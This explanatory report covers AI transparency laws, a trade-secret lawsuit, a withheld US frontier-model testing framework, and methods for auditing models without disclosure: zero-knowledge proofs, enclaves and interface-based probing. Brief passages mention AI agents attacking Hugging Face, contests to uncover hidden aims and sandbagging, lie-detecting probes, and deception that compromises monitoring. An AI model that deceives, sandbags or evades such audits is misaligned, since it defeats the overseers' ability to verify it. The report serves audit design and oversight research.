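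New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow SB 53 closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from SB 53 mainly in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a new office in the state's financial regulator will assess large developers and publish annual reports, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. An office that sees many companies' reports may learn to recognise weak ones, which may be harder for an emergency agency with other duties.

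### Training data and a trade-secret challenge

AB 2013, another Californian law in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how it cleaned them. Unlike SB 53, the law has no exception for trade secrets.

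Elon Musk's company xAI sued at the end of December 2025. It argued that its choice of datasets was valuable because rivals didn't know it, so if the state forced xAI to publish it, the state would be taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law was too vague and forced it to speak.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while xAI's case continued. The judge accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued mostly in general terms and had not shown that it used unusual datasets or cleaned them in an unusual way. The decision was preliminary and based on xAI's evidence, so a company that could point to a particular secret might do better.

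The argument is stronger for some items than for others. A rival could gain a lot from the name of an obscure supplier of excellent data, but very little from a statement that the data include copyrighted books. A developer can also satisfy parts of the law with broad ranges and general descriptions, which protect its secrets but make the summary less useful to a tester.

### Secrets on both sides of a defence contract

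A government that buys a system can require access to it in the contract. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why American military testers need this access. Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because some models are opaque and their outputs depend on the training data in complicated ways. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers take part from the start of development and evaluate the datasets as well as the finished model.

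The contractor usually holds the data and code. Under standard American procurement terms, the government gets only limited rights to software that a company developed entirely at its own expense, and it usually buys commercial products under the same kind of licence as other customers. If a test team discovers after the contract is signed that it needs the training data, it may have to pay extra or do without. The guidebook lists contracting among the areas where testers should work more closely with other officials.

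The military also keeps secrets, so it and a company may each hold information that would explain the other's problem. Suppose a company trains a program to recognise vehicles in drone footage, using pictures it bought or took itself. The armed forces have footage from real operations, showing the camouflage, weather and camera faults that the program will have to handle, but much of it is classified, and the company can't train on footage it isn't allowed to see. The testers can't tell whether a failure comes from a gap in the training pictures unless they can examine those pictures.

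Keeping the footage secret protects the test from contamination. If the program fails, however, the testers may be able to report how often it failed but not show the company which pictures it got wrong. Staff with security clearance can partly solve this problem, though a company that sells mostly to civilians may have few of them.

The guidebook is public, and anyone may distribute it. A government can evidently publish its methods for testing military AI without publishing its weapons data. But the guidebook does not set pass marks for particular weapons, and it leaves most of its guidance on generative AI to later editions.

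### The American framework that nobody outside can read

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 published in the Federal Register, told US officials to create classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of the most advanced commercial models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

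The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". It requires protection for the developers' intellectual property and rules out compulsory licensing. *New AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the protections critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further.

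Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents, citing people briefed at White House meetings. It covers only closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer doesn't release. During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs. The sources said the framework didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" abilities or a national security risk. If storing a model means holding a copy of it, government testers could in principle have white-box access, but this is unclear from the reports.

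On 7 August the non-profit group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis. It sued on 1 September. According to its *Complaint* (2026), an official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy said it wasn't asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

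In mid-September the White House's science office released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly everything of interest was blacked out, except the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

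On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
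| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it couldn't separate out any part for release. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

The business ground for secrecy in the 28 messages is understandable, because the government drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists, and a rival would like to know who a developer's customers are. A hostile state might also want to know which organisations had early access to a powerful hacking tool. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government favoured its friends.

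The grounds for withholding the whole framework are weaker. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified material, and an official reportedly called the framework unclassified in August. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the framework later, which it can do even after someone requests a document, under extra conditions, but the change still needs explaining. The protection for internal deliberation normally covers advice given before a decision, not the rules an agency then applies. The government also claimed a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover more. However, the government had already gone over the framework with selected companies, so the text was no longer purely internal.

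Critics on the left and right object to this selective disclosure. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but asked it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left such developers out of its discussions.

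Protect Democracy adds that independent testers can't tell whether the government looks for the kind of behaviour seen in the attack on Hugging Face, so they may repeat its work or leave a gap in testing. It also doubts that the arrangement is as voluntary as it sounds. In June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models worldwide, with ninety minutes' notice. That directive wasn't issued under the framework, but it might make developers hesitate to refuse an invitation.

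Hsu and Arnesen's results could justify redacting a passage about what the benchmarks measure. They don't justify hiding the rules on who may take part, how long the government keeps a model, who can use it, or how a developer can challenge a decision, because publishing those rules would reveal nothing about the benchmark questions.

### Who sees what

| Regime | Government or regulator | Outside tester | Public | Status in December 2026 |
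|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Documentation and data; source code as a last resort | Notified bodies for some systems, including parameters as a last resort | Limited registration details for some systems | Stand-alone systems from December 2027, products from August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Documents, then access to the model and source code | Only experts the Commission appoints | Summary of training content | In force; older models have until August 2027 |
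| California, SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | No right of access | Risk framework and reports, with redactions explained | In force |
| California, AB 2013 | Same as the public | Same as the public | High-level summary of training data | In force, under challenge in court |
| New York, RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours; a dedicated office | No right of access | Safety framework and the office's annual reports | From January 2027 |
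| US defence purchases | What the contract provides | Government test teams, under the same contract | The guidebook, but few results | Guidance in use |
| US frontier framework | Up to 30 days with a model before partners get it | Chosen partners, possibly; terms unpublished | The executive order and press reports | In use, text withheld |

There is very little evidence that any of these rules make AI systems safer or tests more accurate. European authorities can't yet have used their power to demand source code from makers of high-risk systems, and the AI Office has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months. California's first official summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027. Nobody outside the American framework can check whether it is working well.

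An older law in New York City gives some reason for caution. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to publish bias audits of those tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and reported in 2024 that only 18 had published an audit. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. This is less of a problem for SB 53, which covers a handful of well-known companies, because anyone can notice if one of them publishes nothing, though it is much harder to notice if a company redacts too much of a report it does publish.

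## Trials of methods for testing without full disclosure

A regulator that thinks a company has redacted too much can sometimes demand the missing pages, but it then has to keep them secret. Researchers are working on methods that would answer the regulator's questions without disclosing those pages. A developer might prove mathematically that a result is correct, run the test on a machine that neither side can read, or let testers take measurements inside a model they can't copy.

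### How to prove a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret information without revealing it. The lender could use one to prove how much its approval rates differ between two groups of invented applicants without showing anyone its eleven numbers.

The lender first commits to the model by putting the eleven numbers and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishing the fingerprint. If the lender later changes a weight, the fingerprint no longer matches. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the weights and checking their guesses against the fingerprint. The tester then sends the applicants, and the lender runs the model on them and calculates the gap.

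To build the proof, the lender writes every step of the calculation as an equation. Multiplying an input by a weight is easy to express this way, but other steps need a trick. For example, *c* is the larger of *a* and *b* if

(*c* − *a*)(*c* − *b*) = 0

and neither *c* − *a* nor *c* − *b* is negative. The equation makes *c* equal to one of the two numbers, and the second condition rules out the smaller one. Software combines all the equations into polynomials that match only if every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a comparison at one random point, picked from an enormous range, will almost certainly expose a false proof.

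Finally, the tester runs a short program on the fingerprint, the applicants, the gap and the proof. If the program accepts them, the lender almost certainly used the committed weights. The tester learns nothing about those weights except what the gap reveals. The tester should ask only for the gap, because eleven exact scores would give away the whole model, however good the proofs.

### From flower pictures to a large language model

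In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) tried such proofs on image classifiers and a small film recommender. Their system, ZKAudit, proves that a model's hidden weights came from training on a committed dataset, and then that an audit used the same weights and data. Proving one training step of an image classifier on one picture took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The method also requires less precise arithmetic than usual, which lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three sets of pictures.

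Proving that 1,020 training pictures of flowers didn't resemble a copyright holder's work cost $108. A censorship audit, which estimated how highly the recommender ranked a film, cost $0.42 for an estimate within five percentage points and $10.59 for one within a single point, because five times the precision takes 25 times as many samples. The most expensive audit, which involved training the recommender twice, cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. But the recommender was trained on ratings from only 6,040 people, so this is weak evidence of what a large company would pay.

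Language models are much bigger. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described these proofs as "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve. Anthropic developed it with university researchers and the company StarkWare, and they tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

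| System | Model | Speed of proving |
|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit, 2024 | Small image classifier | 48 to 328 seconds per picture, for training |
| A 2025 system | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 150 seconds per token |
| Attestable, 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second |
| Earlier proof of Maverick | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 tokens per second |

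The second and third rows come from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which warns against comparing them because one system ran on a single processor core and the other on an H100, a powerful AI chip. As of August, outsiders also could not repeat the start-up Attestable's measurements. The two Maverick figures, from Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), at least concern the same model. FlashProve was more than 5,000 times as fast, though better hardware may account for some of that. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) attributes part of its speed to working only with the roughly 17 billion parameters that Maverick uses for each token, and to proving many requests together.

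Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) had put the slowdown in the thousands. Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes and is done only once. After that, each request of 1,024 tokens needs a proof of 18.78 megabytes, which takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. A test with 1,000 such requests would take about 2.6 hours to prove on one H100. The tester would have to download 19 gigabytes and spend nearly five hours checking the proofs one at a time. That is practical for an audit, but hardly for every conversation with a chatbot.

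### What a proof leaves open

FlashProve can't handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, which is less than two pages of English but enough for a short question and answer. The transcripts of OpenAI's agents that METR investigated often ran to millions of tokens, so FlashProve can't yet be used to test agents.

A tester may not need a proof of every answer. If a company used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, checking 90 answers at random would have a 99% chance of exposing it. This works only if the company doesn't know in advance which answers the tester will pick and can't change them afterwards. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) also recommends sampling for large, continuous traffic, and full proofs for audits that someone requests.

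FlashProve may be most useful to testers for exposing a developer that shows them a clean model and gives customers another. If testers and customers both check their proofs against the same fingerprint, the developer can't switch models without someone noticing. The fingerprint covers only the weights, so a developer could still put stricter filters around the model whenever it recognised a tester. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, there are no plans to use FlashProve at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

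The software also needs checking. The team used Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the technical report, the Lean version and the code people run all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

These proofs mainly reduce the risk that testing will reveal trade secrets or that a tester will leak the weights. They don't prevent distillation, which requires only the model's answers. They also don't keep the test secret, because the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them. A developer that has already committed to a model can't adjust it to fit the questions, but it can train its next model on them.

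Developers may also want to prove how they trained a model. ZKAudit can do this for small networks, but it reveals the network's architecture and can't detect whether someone planted harmful examples in the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work to extend such proofs beyond toy examples. It also describes a system that proves a developer followed a fairness rule when training a decision tree, without revealing the tree or the data. A lender that uses a decision tree could reassure a regulator this way, if the regulator agreed with the fairness rule.

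### Sealed machines

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer. The processor encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read what is inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to bring a secret model and a secret test together:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the code that will score the answers.
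2. The enclave starts up and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a certificate that identifies the software in the enclave and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the certificate. They then encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the score to fingerprints of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it. Customers can later check that they are using the model that earned the score.

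An enclave, unlike a zero-knowledge proof, also protects against contamination, because the developer never sees the questions. Releasing only one score limits how much of the weights a dishonest auditor could leak by writing malicious scoring code, because one number can hold very little of a model.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's enclaves with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. They report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure seems to exclude the enclave, since it matches the price they list for ordinary processors without one. They list the price of 100,000 tokens as $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48.

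They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, although the two runs also differed in other settings. The chip can certify that the compressed model came from the original but not that the two behave alike, so if customers use the original, the published score is for a slightly different model.

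Enclaves that include a GPU would avoid much of this. Schnabl and colleagues expect them to bring the extra cost down to about five times, but didn't test one. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried its system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on H100 enclaves that protected both sides' material. The trial shows that a leading developer and a government institute can agree on such an arrangement. But they have so far used it only on small models that aren't in commercial use, and a leading model needs many GPUs working together.

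Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. Security researchers have broken enclaves before, for instance by tampering with how a computer addresses its memory. Nvidia's own document on the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats the chip protects against, according to noze. Whoever houses the machine could attempt such an attack. A developer could try to read the questions, and an auditor could try to steal the weights, so both may prefer a neutral data centre. Running the test on several makers' chips would make a false score much harder to produce, but a leak from any one chip would expose both the questions and the weights.

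A certificate identifies the code in the enclave but doesn't show that the code is safe. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how an auditor can compare the certificate with the fingerprint of published source code. Someone still has to read that source code for back doors. In a recent investigation, a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited to see whether anyone used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to such providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. That provider's customers had presumably chosen it for its security, but three companies are too few to judge the technology by.

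AI companies have their own reasons to improve enclaves. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have studied using them to protect customers' data and Anthropic's weights, and Miller reports that OpenAI is testing a similar service. If these become ordinary products, testers can use them without asking a developer to build anything special.

### Measuring a model's insides from a distance

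Testers learn little from either method described so far about why a model behaves as it does. A developer can help them learn more by keeping the model on its own machines and letting testers examine it through an interface, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. To look for lies, for instance, a tester would send a few thousand prompts and name a hidden layer. The interface would run the model, record the activations in that layer, train a probe on them and return the probe's score.

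If the interface returned exact activations from every stage, a tester could rebuild much of a model without ever downloading it. Many steps inside a network work like the loan model, so a tester who can see the exact numbers that go into such a step and the numbers that come out can solve for its weights in the same way. For a step with 10,000 inputs, 10,001 independent measurements are enough. The interface could instead return activations from one layer only, or just the probe's score. A tester might not lose much from the first restriction, since one hidden layer helped almost as much as six in Goyal and colleagues' experiments on lies.

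There is little published evidence on how well testers work through such an interface. In the contests to find hidden aims and sandbagging, testers with deep access could mostly run whatever they liked. Testers who must request each measurement may skip the unplanned checks that sometimes turn out to matter. A contest between one team with the weights and another with only the interface would show how much the interface limits testers.

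Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which a "clean team" examines a rival's secrets in a closed room and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. A developer could also lend testers monitored computers, or divide an audit so that no single tester sees everything. Brundage and colleagues also want to keep the company from watching the test and training on it. That is difficult if the model runs on the company's machines, where every prompt leaves a record.

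Controlled access therefore reduces the risk to weights and trade secrets, but does little to prevent contamination unless the developer adds an enclave. It helps understanding more than the other two methods do, because testers can investigate odd results. Someone who stole a tester's password could also take measurements, though the developer could cancel the password, as METR did with its stolen key.

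### How much assurance an audit can give

These methods all concern a particular model, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies. An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company, for example because it uses a riskier model only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so even a flawless proof about one of OpenAI's public models would not have covered them.

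Brundage and colleagues think publishing more information wouldn't be enough, because many details about safety and security should stay confidential and most readers couldn't interpret them. They propose that auditors get deep access under strict protection and use four levels of assurance to state how far readers can rely on the result.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the audit could still miss | Expected to be possible |
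|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with output probabilities and written reasoning | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, safety documents, interviews, some training data | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
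| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, checks on the chips | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

They made these forecasts in January 2026, and the last two assumed that serious investment would begin soon. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year above that, but call these figures very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, about as long as a level 2 audit, and held similar interviews, but covered only one question. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that test AI companies, including METR, and would gain work if companies adopted it. The levels are still useful because a reader can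 see from them what an auditor has taken on trust.

At level 1, auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. At level 2, they have to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, which FlashProve could do if a developer adopted it. At level 4, they assume that the company may be cheating. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between the United States and China, where the inspector is also a rival, as in the arms-control model. Cryptographic records and sealed hardware matter most there, because a government is unlikely to give a rival's inspectors the access that a company might give a hired auditor.

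High assurance usually requires less secrecy, because an auditor who trusts the company less has to see more of it. Proofs and enclaves could weaken this trade-off for things that can be calculated, such as a score, a gap between groups or the amount of computing used in training. An auditor can't use them to find out whether staff ignore the safety rules. For that, Brundage and colleagues rely on interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They also think auditors should count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

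### Proven scores on bad tests

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) propose that developers attach zero-knowledge proofs to the scores they report for their own secret models. If Epic had done this for the accuracy figures of its sepsis model, the proof would probably have been valid, but hospitals wouldn't have learned from it that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes.

Sealing a test can make its faults harder to find. OpenAI discovered the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro by reading them. If an enclave had released only the overall score, the developer couldn't have looked at the answers marked wrong and noticed that some were right. An auditor who uses an enclave should therefore have independent specialists check the questions before sealing them, and should give the developer a way to challenge a result, perhaps by letting a specialist whom both sides trust read the failed answers.

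People may also take a certificate to mean more than it does. A hospital manager who reads that a model's score is "cryptographically proven" could easily conclude that the model is safe, when the proof shows only that the score was calculated correctly. The data scientists who misread explanation charts were experts with time to study them, and a certificate gives the manager even less to examine. Developers could reduce this risk by printing the exact claim next to the proof, including who chose the test, what it counted as a correct answer and which patients it covered.
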